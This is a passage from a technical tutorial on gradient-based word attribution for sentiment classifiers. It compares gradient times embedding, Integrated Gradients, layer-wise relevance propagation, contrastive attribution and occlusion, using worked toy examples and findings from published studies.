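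Some papers take the absolute value of the product. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas did this to rank sentences, and Jain and Wallace did it to check whether attention weights, which set how much each position contributes to a network's output, match other measures of importance. In the toy example, "not" gets 4 and "good" gets 2. The absolute value estimates how much removing a word would move the score, but not in which direction. Like the signed product, and unlike saliency, it is zero for a word whose vector is zero.

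Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradient, so their score leaves out any effect a word has by shifting attention to or from other words. Actually removing the word includes that effect.

The numbers also depend on the choice of output. The next table gives the estimated and actual differences for "the film is not good". The actual difference is the output on the full text minus the output with the word removed.

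| Output | "good", estimated | "good", actual | "not", estimated | "not", actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference f | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Probability of "positive" | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.42 | −0.76 |
| Loss for the label "positive" | 1.76 | 1.43 | 3.52 | 2.00 |

As with saliency, switching to the probability p multiplies every word's value by p(1 − p), about 0.1 here. The products now estimate changes in probability, but they are no longer exact because softmax is nonlinear.

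With two classes, this relation holds for the difference between the scores, not for either score alone. A network can make "positive" more probable by lowering the negative score, and the gradient of the positive score doesn't reflect this. Poerner and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their Yelp results, where gradient times embedding did better with the probability than with the class score on all five networks. On the convolutional network, its hit rate rose from 86 to 95 per cent. Bastings and colleagues, whose classifiers had a single output for the two classes, found little difference between using the probability and using the score.

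The loss in the table is −log p, which training usually minimises. It falls as the label becomes more probable, so its products have the opposite sign, and a positive number marks a word that counts against the label. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas used the loss, but computed it for the opposite of the predicted label. Wang and colleagues used the log-probability of each answer, which is the negative of this loss, so a positive number marks a word that supports the answer. Wallace and colleagues describe changes in confidence, class score and loss as equivalent. They are related, but a reader needs to know which one produced a heatmap to interpret the size and sign of its numbers.

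## Where the linear estimate fails, and the methods that correct it

Gradient times embedding predicts a large change from the slope at one point, so it misses any change in the slope along the way. Let e be the vector of the removed word, g the gradient with respect to it and H the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Then

f(x) − f(without the word) = g · e − ½ eᵀHe + higher-order terms

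The estimate keeps only g · e and drops the next term, which measures how much the output curves between the word's vector and zero. The formula also covers removing several words at once if e and g list the entries for all of them. H then includes second derivatives with respect to an entry of one word's vector and an entry of another's.

### Words that act together

In "the film is not good", the estimates of −4 for "not" and −2 for "good" were exact because the quadratic term is zero for any single word. They add up to −6, but removing both words makes a difference of −2.

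The quadratic term accounts for the missing 4. The mixed second derivative of S(1 − 2N) with respect to S and N is −2. "Good" contributes 2 to S and "not" contributes 1 to N, so ½ eᵀHe = 2 × 1 × (−2) = −4. The ½ cancels because H contains each pair twice. Subtracting −4 from the linear estimate of −6 gives −2.

Multiplied out, the score is S − 2SN, or 2 − 4. The −4 term exists only while both words are present, so removing either word removes all of it. Each single-word estimate correctly includes the whole −4, so the error comes from adding the estimates, which counts the −4 twice.

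Occlusion has the same problem, because the true effects of removing each word alone also add up to −6, while the total effect is −2. Any method whose word scores add up to −2 must therefore give at least one word a score that differs from the effect of removing it alone.

### Saturation

Suppose a text contains three words with the vector (2, 0), such as "good, good, good". The toy classifier gives it a score of 6 and a probability of 0.9975. The probability curve is almost flat there, so each word's Taylor estimate for the probability is only 0.0049.

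| Words removed | Actual fall in probability | Taylor estimate | Estimate with quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 | 0.0098 |
| 2 | 0.1167 | 0.0099 | 0.0295 |
| 3 | 0.4975 | 0.0148 | 0.0590 |

The quadratic term improves the linear estimate slightly for one word and hardly at all for three. It also requires roughly one more backward pass per word.

Explaining the score instead of the probability avoids the problem here, since each word contributes exactly 2 to the score, but it does not help when the flat region is inside the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is zero, although setting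 x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. All the higher derivatives at x = 2 are also zero, so adding more Taylor terms does not help.

### When a zero vector does not mean "no word"

For each token, BERT adds together vectors for the word, its position and the segment of text it belongs to. It then normalises the sum by subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The vectors (5, 2, −1) and (10, 4, −2) both become (1.22, 0, −1.22), because doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation.

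Let z be the summed vector of one token and F(z) the class score with all other tokens fixed. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, for any positive number c,

F(cz) = F(z)

The right-hand side does not depend on c, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to c must be zero:

z · ∇F(cz) = 0

Setting c = 1 gives z · ∇F(z) = 0, a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The gradient's product with the summed vector is therefore close to zero for every token, whether the word is "terrible" or "the".

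Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derive the same result in *XAI for Transformers*, with the small constant ε included. Passing back through a normalisation layer multiplies the total of gradient times input by ε / (ε + variance), which they call a "relevance collapse". This holds for the numbers the layer normalises together, which in BERT are the entries of one token's vector. The argument does not apply exactly to GPT-2 and Llama, because they also carry an unnormalised copy of the summed vector forward.

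Replacing z with the zero vector can still change BERT's score a lot. The whole change happens extremely close to zero, where the tiny constant starts to matter, so the slope at z does not reflect it.

Practitioners usually compute the attribution from either the word's own vector in the embedding matrix, before BERT adds the position and segment vectors, or the vector that comes out of the normalisation. With the first choice, the attribution estimates the effect of removing the word's vector but keeping its position vector. Suppose the word's vector is (4, 0, 0), the position's is (1, 2, −1), and the output is the first entry after normalisation. The gradient is about (0.07, −0.14, 0.07). Its dot product with the word's vector is 0.27 and with the position's vector −0.27, so the two cancel, as Euler's theorem requires. Removing the word's vector lowers the output from 1.22 to 0.27, a fall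 of 0.96. The estimated fall of 0.27 has the right sign but is less than a third of the true effect.

BERT's training data also never included a position without a word. The baseline can instead be a mask or padding token. If b is that token's vector, the estimate becomes g · (e − b), and the position vectors cancel because both tokens have the same one. BERT's pretraining on general text included mask tokens, but they may not be neutral for a classifier later trained on complete reviews.

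The measured effect of removing an input also depends on the baseline. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained 50 tiny LSTMs to subtract one number in a sequence from another. When they measured each input's effect by setting it to zero and rerunning the network, on average only a quarter of the total effect fell on the two numbers that mattered, compared with 98 per cent for gradient times input, the Taylor estimate of the same effect. They suggest that the networks handled the altered sequences poorly because every training sequence had two such numbers.

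### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by averaging the gradient over many points between a baseline and the input. They call the method Integrated Gradients. For a word with vector e and baseline vector b, the attribution is

(e − b) · (average gradient for this word along the straight line from baseline to input)

All the words move along the line together, so with a zero baseline and the text "good, good, good", each word's vector is (1, 0) halfway and the score is 3. The product of a word's gradient with (2, 0) is 0.5 at the start, 0.09 halfway and 0.0049 at the end. Its average over the whole line is 0.1658.

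The three attributions add up to 0.4975, which is the probability for the text minus the probability for the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (e − b) · gradient over all the words. Adding up these changes from one end of the line to the other gives the total change.

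A program samples the line at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the exact value, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. In the example above, their formula gives 0.153 with 20 steps and 0.161 with 50. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the right total and to take more steps if they don't.

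Completeness doesn't ensure that Integrated Gradients accurately predicts the effect of removing one word. Its attribution of 0.1658 is more than ten times the actual effect of 0.0155, and the plain Taylor estimate of 0.0049 is closer. Deleting the three words one after another lowers the probability by 0.0155, then 0.1012, then 0.3808, and the average of these is 0.1658. Integrated Gradients divides the total effect equally among the three identical words, which is useful for learning which words the whole prediction depends on. To predict a single removal, one could move only that word along the line and keep the others fixed. Completeness then guarantees the exact answer, but occlusion gives the same answer with one extra run of the model.

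Negation shows the same gap. For "the film is not good", the derivative with respect to sentiment is 1 − 2N, which falls from 1 to −1 as N rises from 0 to 1. Its average is 0, so "good" gets an attribution of 0, while "not" gets −2. The total is correct, but the method splits the interaction of −4 equally between the two words, which leaves "good" with 2 − 2 = 0. Removing "good" would move the score from −2 to 0, so its zero attribution does not mean that the word had no effect. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address interactions between inputs.

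An equal split is also only one possibility. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x, y), the smaller of two numbers, at x = 1 and y = 3 with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives x the whole output of 1, because x is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives x and y half each. They concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

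They defend the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, and they prove that no other single path always does. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers new sets of axioms that do single out the method. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness but may not treat interchangeable inputs alike. These axioms narrow down how to divide credit among words, but satisfying them does not guarantee that a word's share matches the effect of removing it.

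Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images. A black image is a valid image, but Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a text of zero vectors is not a valid text. They recommend it anyway, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can represent a word with no importance. They also recommend a baseline for which the model's score is near zero. For their translation network, they kept the tokens that mark the start and end of the sentence and set the rest to zero.

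Changing the baseline can change the attributions a lot. If the baseline vector in the "good, good, good" example is (−1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the baseline's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.047 and each word's attribution rises from 0.166 to 0.317. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) leaves the method out of its comparison partly for this reason. In normal use, there is no correct answer to tune the baseline or the number of steps against.

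In BERT, a line from the summed vectors to zero doesn't work. Every point on the line except zero itself has the same normalised vectors, so the gradient products are close to zero at every step, and so are the attributions. Checking the attributions' total would reveal the error. Starting from mask tokens avoids the problem, although the points in between are mixtures of mask and word vectors, which the model never saw in training.

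Integrated Gradients also loses much of the speed of gradient methods. With fifty steps, it needs fifty forward and backward passes, more than occlusion needs for a typical Treebank sentence.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is also designed to produce scores that add up to the output, but it needs only one backward pass. It starts with the class score and works back through the network, dividing each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it.

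In a linear layer, unit j has the value zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where the w's are weights and bⱼ is a constant. The most common rule for text divides the relevance in proportion to each input's contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ

The small number ε, called a stabiliser, prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 10 and a value of 5, which is the sum of contributions of 6 and −1 from its inputs. Without the stabiliser, the inputs get relevances of 12 and −2. An activation function passes its relevance back unchanged. At the word vectors, a word's attribution is the sum of the relevances of its vector's entries.

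Arras, Puri and colleagues prove that LRP's linear rule with ε = 0 is the same as gradient times input. If Rⱼ is zⱼ times the gradient at unit j, the two zⱼ's cancel, leaving zᵢ times the gradient at unit i. ReLU fits this pattern because it either passes a value on with slope 1 or outputs 0. So does max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. As Arras, Osman and colleagues point out, LRP without a stabiliser therefore equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLU and max-pooling. It also fails in the same cases. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none to x, even though Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that handle such cases.

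Gradient times input and LRP are no longer equal with other activation functions. At an input of 3, where tanh is almost flat, gradient times input passes back only 3 per cent of the relevance, while LRP passes back all of it. LRP therefore avoids the saturation problem that may have hidden the word "hate" in Li and colleagues' plain recurrent network.

LSTMs multiply values by gates, and these products need a further rule. Arras and colleagues (2017) assign all the relevance to the value and none to the gate, reasoning that the gate has already had its effect by setting the product's size. Another rule splits the relevance equally between the two. The table applies both rules to "the film is not good", with 1 − 2N as the gate under the first rule.

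| Method | "good" | "not" | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each word alone | −2 | −4 | – | −6 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0 | −2 | – | −2 |
| LRP, no relevance to the gate | −2 | 0 | – | −2 |
| LRP, equal split, score written S(1 − 2N) | −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| LRP, equal split, score written S − 2SN | 0 | −2 | – | −2 |

In each of the four lower rows, the attributions add up to the score, but the values for both words differ between rows. The first LRP rule assigns zero to "not", although removing that word has the largest effect. The last two rows apply the same rule to the same function and differ only in how the formula is written.

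*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this objection with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, equal splitting attributes 6 to the 2, 6 to the 3 and 12 to the 4. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the attributions are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases. The paper also compares two versions of a small attention network, trained on images of digits, that differ only in the order of their matrix multiplications. The attributions from the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, although the outputs were the same. Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions for both, since it uses only derivatives of the function.

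On a real LSTM, the gate rule gives negations nonzero relevance. Arras, Osman and colleagues applied it to the bidirectional LSTM of Li and colleagues, using two-word phrases made of a negation and a clearly positive word. With the negative class as the target, the average relevance was 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. They label these phrases "not good", but the negations were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". The averages cover only the 213 phrases that the network correctly classified as negative.

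These numbers are a poor guide to what happens when a word is removed, even though they look sensible, since the negation supports the negative label and "good" counts against it. Arras, Osman and colleagues had kept only negations that the network labels neutral on their own. Deleting the positive word therefore changes the label from negative to neutral, whereas its relevance of −1.4 suggests that the label would become more firmly negative.

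The sign of a negation's relevance depends on its context, which a fixed score per word could not show. In heatmaps for the class "very negative", Arras and colleagues (2017) found that "not" and "n't" had positive relevance before words like "funny" and "worth", and negative relevance before "horrible" and "waste".

### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers such as BERT also multiply values that depend on the input. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from across the text, using softmax to compute the weights from the tokens. Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input generally fails to preserve the total in these layers, in addition to the collapse at normalisation. They propose treating the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants during the backward pass. A programmer can do this by telling the software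 not to differentiate them and then computing gradient times input as usual, which takes no longer than the ordinary method.

This corrects the estimate in the normalisation example. With the standard deviation fixed at 2.45, the gradient becomes about (0.27, −0.14, −0.14), and its product with the summed vector is 1.22, which equals the output. The word's share is 1.09 and the position's is 0.14. The actual effect of removing the word's vector was 0.96, so the new estimate is much closer than the old one of 0.27. The changes also improved on plain gradient times input in both of Ali and colleagues' tests on all nine datasets, including SST-2 and IMDb. On the film reviews, the normalisation change helped more than the attention change.

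In the example, a relevance of 0.14 stays with the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP ignored this part, so the relevance assigned to the words did not add up to the output. They score each token's position separately, then combine that score with the word's. However, they add up only the positive contributions, which is a serious loss for sentiment because the final score cannot show that a word counted against the target class.

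Holding the attention weights constant has a drawback too. If a word matters because it directs attention to another word, it gets no credit for that. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore split the relevance equally between the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, and pass the weights' half back through the softmax. If softmax input i is xᵢ, its output is sᵢ and the relevance arriving at that output is Rᵢ, the input gets

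xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Softmax turns the inputs 3 and 0 into about 0.953 and 0.047. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first output, the first input gets 3 × (1 − 0.953), or about 0.14, the second gets 0, and the rest is lost. Achtibat and colleagues justify the loss by noting that softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output does not come from the inputs. But Arras, Puri and colleagues show that this rule is again gradient times input, applied to the softmax alone. It brings saturation back, because the slope of softmax is close to zero when one token gets almost all the attention.

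You et al. compared the two versions on BERT classifiers trained on the Stanford Treebank and IMDb. They removed each token by hiding it from the attention layers, measured how much the predicted class's score changed, and correlated these changes with the attributions within each text. On the Treebank, the average correlation was 0.52 with the attention weights held constant, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On IMDb, the averages were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00. Applying the constant-weights rule to one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers.

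The result for Integrated Gradients may look worse than it is. You et al. scaled each text's attributions to add up to 1, and dividing by a negative total reverses every sign. If this happened often, positive and negative correlations would cancel in the average. The toy examples also show that a method that divides a total among words can work as intended without predicting the effect of removing a single word.

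It is also not settled which of the two LRP versions is better. Arras, Puri and colleagues tested whether attributions identify the subject that determines a verb's form. AttnLRP did better than the constant-weights version on BERT but mostly worse on GPT-2, and they could not explain the difference. For a question about single words in a short review, there is little reason to rely on either version, because 20 runs of the classifier directly measure the effect of removing each word.

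## Explaining the opposite label without changing the text

Switching the explained label changes the attributions but not the text or the prediction. With two classes, the attributions change sign and keep their relative sizes, though their overall scale is sometimes very different. With three or more classes, the ranking of words by attribution size can also change.

### Two classes and the log loss

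Let f again be the positive score minus the negative score, and p the probability of "positive". The loss is −log p for the label "positive" and −log(1 − p) for the label "negative". A small increase in f raises p at the rate p(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the rate for log p, which is 1 − p, and the same steps give −p for log(1 − p). Therefore

gradient of the loss for "positive" = −(1 − p) ∇f

gradient of the loss for "negative" = p ∇f

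The gradients for the two labels are both multiples of ∇f. Flipping the label from "positive" to "negative" multiplies every entry of the gradient by −p/(1 − p), which equals −e^f. Every gradient-times-embedding product therefore changes sign and its magnitude is multiplied by e^f, so the ranking of words by magnitude stays the same.

That factor can be large. The toy classifier gives "good, good, good" a score of f = 6, and e⁶ is about 403. The table shows the loss on the full text minus the loss with one "good" removed.

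| | Label "positive" | Label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Factor multiplying ∇f | −0.0025 | 0.9975 |
| Estimated effect of one "good" | −0.0049 | 1.9951 |
| Actual effect | −0.0157 | 1.9843 |

The estimate for the opposite label is within 1 per cent of the true effect, while the estimate for the predicted label is less than a third of it. The loss for "negative" is log(1 + e^f), which is almost a straight line when f is large, so its slope predicts the effect well. The loss for "positive" is almost flat when f is large, so its slope underestimates the effect. Flipping the label therefore avoids the saturation that softmax causes, but not saturation inside the network.

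### The inverted label

Denil and colleagues used the opposite label when they ranked the sentences of IMDb reviews by importance. They ran the network on a review, inverted its prediction and used this "pseudo-label" as the true label in the loss function. They said they did this because it induces "the greatest loss". The derivation suggests a better reason, which they do not mention. When a model is confident, the loss gradient for its own prediction almost vanishes, while the factor multiplying ∇f for the opposite label is never below 0.5.

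But the inverted label can hardly have affected which sentences they extracted, because they took absolute values and compared sentences only within a review. With two classes, both labels then give the same order, except when rounding interferes. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability with f = 18 rounds to exactly 1, so a program that computes 1 − p gets zero for every word. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes a similar failure with images. When the predicted class had a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the gradient of the probability vanished and the heatmap failed, but the gradient of the class score still worked.

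The factor matters more when comparing or averaging attributions across texts. Suppose "good" contributes 2 to f in two reviews, one with f = 1 and one with f = 6. With the predicted label, its attributions have magnitudes of 0.54 and 0.005, so an average over many reviews mostly reflects those with f near 0. With the opposite label, the magnitudes are 1.46 and 2.00.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found the same problem when tracing a language model's answers back to its training documents. They took gradients with respect to the model's parameters, but the log loss again contributes a factor of 1 − p. A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so tokens the model predicts confidently contribute very little to it. Yu and colleagues replaced log p with the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which removes the factor. In one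 experiment with invented facts, a simple gradient method recovered 35 per cent of the correct documents with this change alone, up from 1 per cent.

In a two-class classifier, the log-odds are f. Differentiating f gives "good" an attribution of 2 in both reviews and makes the inverted label unnecessary.

### When the two class scores are not mirror images

Many two-class networks output a separate score for each class, and people often differentiate only one of them. To explain the opposite label, they differentiate the other score, which does not necessarily reverse the sign of each word's attribution. For example, if the word "film" adds 3 to both scores, its attribution is 3 for both labels, although it has no effect on the probability of either.

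Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this point in general form. Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss gradients unchanged, but it can make the gradient of each score almost anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the scores tended to highlight the same corner of the picture for every class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

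*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) examined sentiment classifiers that nobody had tampered with, and the problem hardly appeared in them. The paper applied layer-wise relevance propagation to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and compared attributions for the predicted class's score with attributions for the difference between the two classes' scores. The two sets of attributions had a correlation above 0.99 on both SST-2 and DynaSent, another sentiment dataset.

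Training probably explains this. The derivatives of the log loss with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, so each training step changes the two classes' output weights by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum stays near its small random starting value, and the scores end up nearly the negatives of each other. Poerner and colleagues' results on Yelp reviews suggest that this is not true of every network, but using f avoids having to check whether it is.

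### Three or more classes

With more classes, a target has several alternatives. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of the log loss for a target class t:

gradient of the loss = p₁∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + … + pₙ∇zₙ − ∇z_t

Each z is a class score, and each p is the probability of that class. The loss gradient is the probability-weighted sum of the gradients of all the class scores, minus the gradient of the target class's score. Changing the target changes only the last term, but that term changes by different amounts for different words, so the ranking of the words can change.

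Take a three-class linear classifier and the text "decent and moving". The word "decent" makes a negative label unlikely but doesn't favor either of the other two, while "moving" supports only "positive".

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "decent" to the score | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution of "moving" to the score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |

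For "decent", the probability-weighted sum is 0.705 × 2 + 0.259 × 2 = 1.93. The word's attribution for each label is this sum minus the word's contribution to that label's score. A positive attribution again counts against the label.

| Word | Loss for "positive" | Loss for "neutral" | Loss for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| decent | −0.07 | −0.07 | 1.93 |
| moving | −0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

"Moving" matters about four times as much as "decent" when the label is "positive", but "decent" matters almost three times as much as "moving" when the label is "negative".

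For the label "positive", the gradient of the positive score alone would rank "decent" (2) above "moving" (1). Removing each word supports the ranking from the loss, which puts "moving" first. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.705 to 0.468 without "moving", but only to 0.576 without "decent". Removing "decent" has less effect because the word raises the score of "neutral", the main competing label, as much as it raises the score of "positive".

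Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, show that the gradient of a class's probability is proportional to the gradient of its score minus a weighted average of the other classes' score gradients. The weights are the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, an attribution for "positive" compares it with a mixture of 88 per cent "neutral" and 12 per cent "negative". For "negative", the mixture is 73 per cent "positive" and 27 per cent "neutral".

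When two classes share nearly all the probability, the explanations of their probabilities are nearly mirror images, as in a two-class classifier. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) observed this in a bird species classifier in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. Heatmaps for the two most likely species looked much alike when computed from the class scores, but almost complementary when computed from the probabilities.

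### Naming the alternative

Contrastive attribution compares the target with one named alternative, called the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, differentiate the target's score minus the foil's:

attribution = ∇(z_target − z_foil) · e

They also take the L1 norm of the same gradient, and define a version of occlusion that subtracts the foil's change in score from the target's. In their example, a language model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times embedding usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction. Here that is "from", which explains the "-ing" form but not the choice of verb. The evidence for "barking" includes "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

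Contrastive attribution explains the target class's score minus the foil's. In "decent and moving", the attributions for "positive" rather than "neutral" are 0 for "decent" and 1 for "moving". For "positive" rather than "negative", they are 2 and 1. Any function added to all the scores cancels in the subtraction, which answers Srinivas and Fleuret's objection. In a two-class sentiment model, the difference is f or −f, so contrastive attribution is the attribution for f, and swapping the target and foil reverses every sign without the rescaling by e^f.

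The subtraction is easy, but choosing the foil may be hard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which explains why Elmo drank water instead of nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) adds that people often assume their own foil, which may differ from the one the explanation addresses. Someone who asks why a review is "positive" could have "neutral" or "negative" in mind, and the word "decent" is relevant only to the contrast with "negative".

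Yin and Neubig tested whether naming the foil helps people predict a model's choice by asking ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had ranked higher. The students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with ordinary gradient times embedding and 65.6 per cent with the contrastive version. The gain is small, and the task favoured the contrastive version because the students always had to decide between two named words.

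On tasks with more than two classes, how much naming the foil changed the attributions depended on the model. Eberle and colleagues had models classify short biographies into five medical occupations, then correlated the contrastive attributions with the ordinary ones. The correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa models of three sizes, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which generates its label as text. The two differed more when the model was unsure, probably because a biography with similar scores for two occupations contains many words that support both, and the subtraction cancels their contributions.

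In a language model, any other token in the vocabulary can serve as the foil. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied errors on four benchmarks by attributing the score of a wrong token minus that of a correct one, the foil. They looked for the first wrong token in each response and required that replacing it with the foil lead to a correct answer. Depending on the benchmark, only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures yielded a usable pair. The attributions for these pairs were informative in some cases but not in others.

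### The true class or the predicted class

Explaining the true class instead of the predicted class changes the attributions only when the model misclassifies a text, because otherwise the two classes are the same. With two classes, the change reverses the attributions' signs. For example, if the word "must-see" leads the model to label a negative review positive, its attribution is positive for the predicted class and negative for the true class. Both values are correct, but a heatmap can mislead a developer if it isn't labeled with the class being explained.

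Arras, Osman and colleagues used the true class as the target when they removed words from five-class sentiment sentences to see how accuracy changed. This makes sense for misclassified sentences, where they wanted to find the words that worked against the right answer. For understanding a single prediction, they recommend the predicted class. They found its heatmaps more helpful, and suggest that this is because the model is most confident about that class.

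Their evidence is informal and comes from one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. In one example, the network misclassified the sentence "it never fails to engage us". The heatmap for the predicted class suggested that the network had ignored "never", and they think the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed it. There is also a simpler argument for the same advice. Someone investigating an error usually wants to know what led to the model's label, and when a model is in use, there is no true label to explain.

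With five classes, the reason a classifier predicts one label can differ from the reason it doesn't predict the correct one. A contrastive attribution with the true class as the foil addresses both. Using the true label with the log loss also has the drawback that errors can dominate an average over a dataset, because the factor multiplying ∇f is close to 1 for a confident error and close to 0 for a confident correct prediction.

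### What a change of target leaves open

Yin and Neubig distinguish contrastive explanations, which address why a model predicts one output rather than another, from counterfactual ones, which address how to change the input so that the model predicts the other. Changing the target class helps only with contrastive explanations, and with two classes it adds no information, because the attributions for both labels come from the same ∇f. It cannot show whether the model's prediction would change if the review were rewritten to reverse its sentiment.

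On "the film is good" (S = 2, N = 0), the toy classifier, f = S(1 − 2N), and a linear one, f = S − 4N, both have a score of 2 and a gradient of (1, −4) for every word. Saliency and gradient times embedding are therefore identical for the two classifiers, for either label. On "the film is not bad", however, the toy classifier's score is 2 and the linear one's is −6.

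## Removing one word: predicted and actual changes

Gradient times embedding predicts how far the class score would fall without a given word. To check the prediction, one can remove the word and run the classifier again, a procedure called leave-one-out or occlusion. But most networks have no built-in way to represent a missing word, and the usual substitutes can give different results.

### Ways to remove a word

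One can remove a word by setting its vector to zero, by cutting it out and closing the gap, or by replacing it with a special token. This can be BERT's mask token, the padding token that fills short texts up to a fixed length, or the unknown token that stands for words outside the vocabulary. In a transformer, one can also leave the text unchanged and block attention to the word, so that no other token uses its vector. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compare zeroing, cutting, masking, blocking attention and marginalising, which averages the model's predictions over words that could fill the gap.

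The choice matters even for the averaging classifier from the earlier example, which gives "good film" a score of 1. Suppose the words keep their toy vectors and the mask token, which training never adjusted, has the vector (−1, 0).

| Method | Score without "good" | Score without "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor estimate, g · e | 0 | 1 |
| Zero vector | 0 | 1 |
| Cut and close the gap | 0 | 2 |
| Mask token | −0.5 | 0.5 |
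| Block attention | 0 | 2 |

The last row treats the average as an attention layer that gives each word a weight of one half. Blocking "film" before the softmax raises the weight of "good" to 1, which has the same effect as cutting "film". Setting the weight of "film" to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the weight of "good", would have the same effect as replacing "film" with a zero vector.

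The Taylor score g · e estimates only the effect of replacing the word's vector with zeros. For masking, the version with the mask token as baseline, g · (e − b), gives the correct falls of 1.5 for "good" and 0.5 for "film". No such formula covers the other two methods, because cutting the word changes the input at every later position, and blocking attention to it changes the attention weights inside the network but not the word's vector.

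In one experiment on a recurrent network, Arras, Osman and colleagues removed up to three words from film-review sentences and got similar results whether they cut the words out or set their vectors to zero. They also cite an experiment on verb agreement in which cutting gave worse attributions than zeroing. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over cutting, masking and blocking attention, which makes them less dependent on one method but hides any disagreement between the three.

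### Erasure

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) turned removal into a general method for studying networks. Li and Jurafsky had also worked on the earlier gradient heatmaps for "I hate the movie". In the new paper, they and Monroe argue that those heatmaps assume too much by treating the score as a linear combination of the input features.

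Their method erases a word and measures the relative change in the loss for the correct label:

importance = (loss without the word − loss with the word) / loss with the word

The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, but its reported values match the order used here, since they are positive for words that help the model. It ranks each word by its average value over all test examples that contain it.

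On the Stanford Treebank, "masterpiece" scored 104 for a bidirectional LSTM, 32 for an ordinary LSTM and 3.3 for a plain recurrent network. "Disaster" scored 3.7, 3.4 and 0.02 for the same three models. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky conclude that the LSTMs are more sensitive to sentiment words and, like the earlier heatmap paper, suggest that the LSTMs' gates are the reason.

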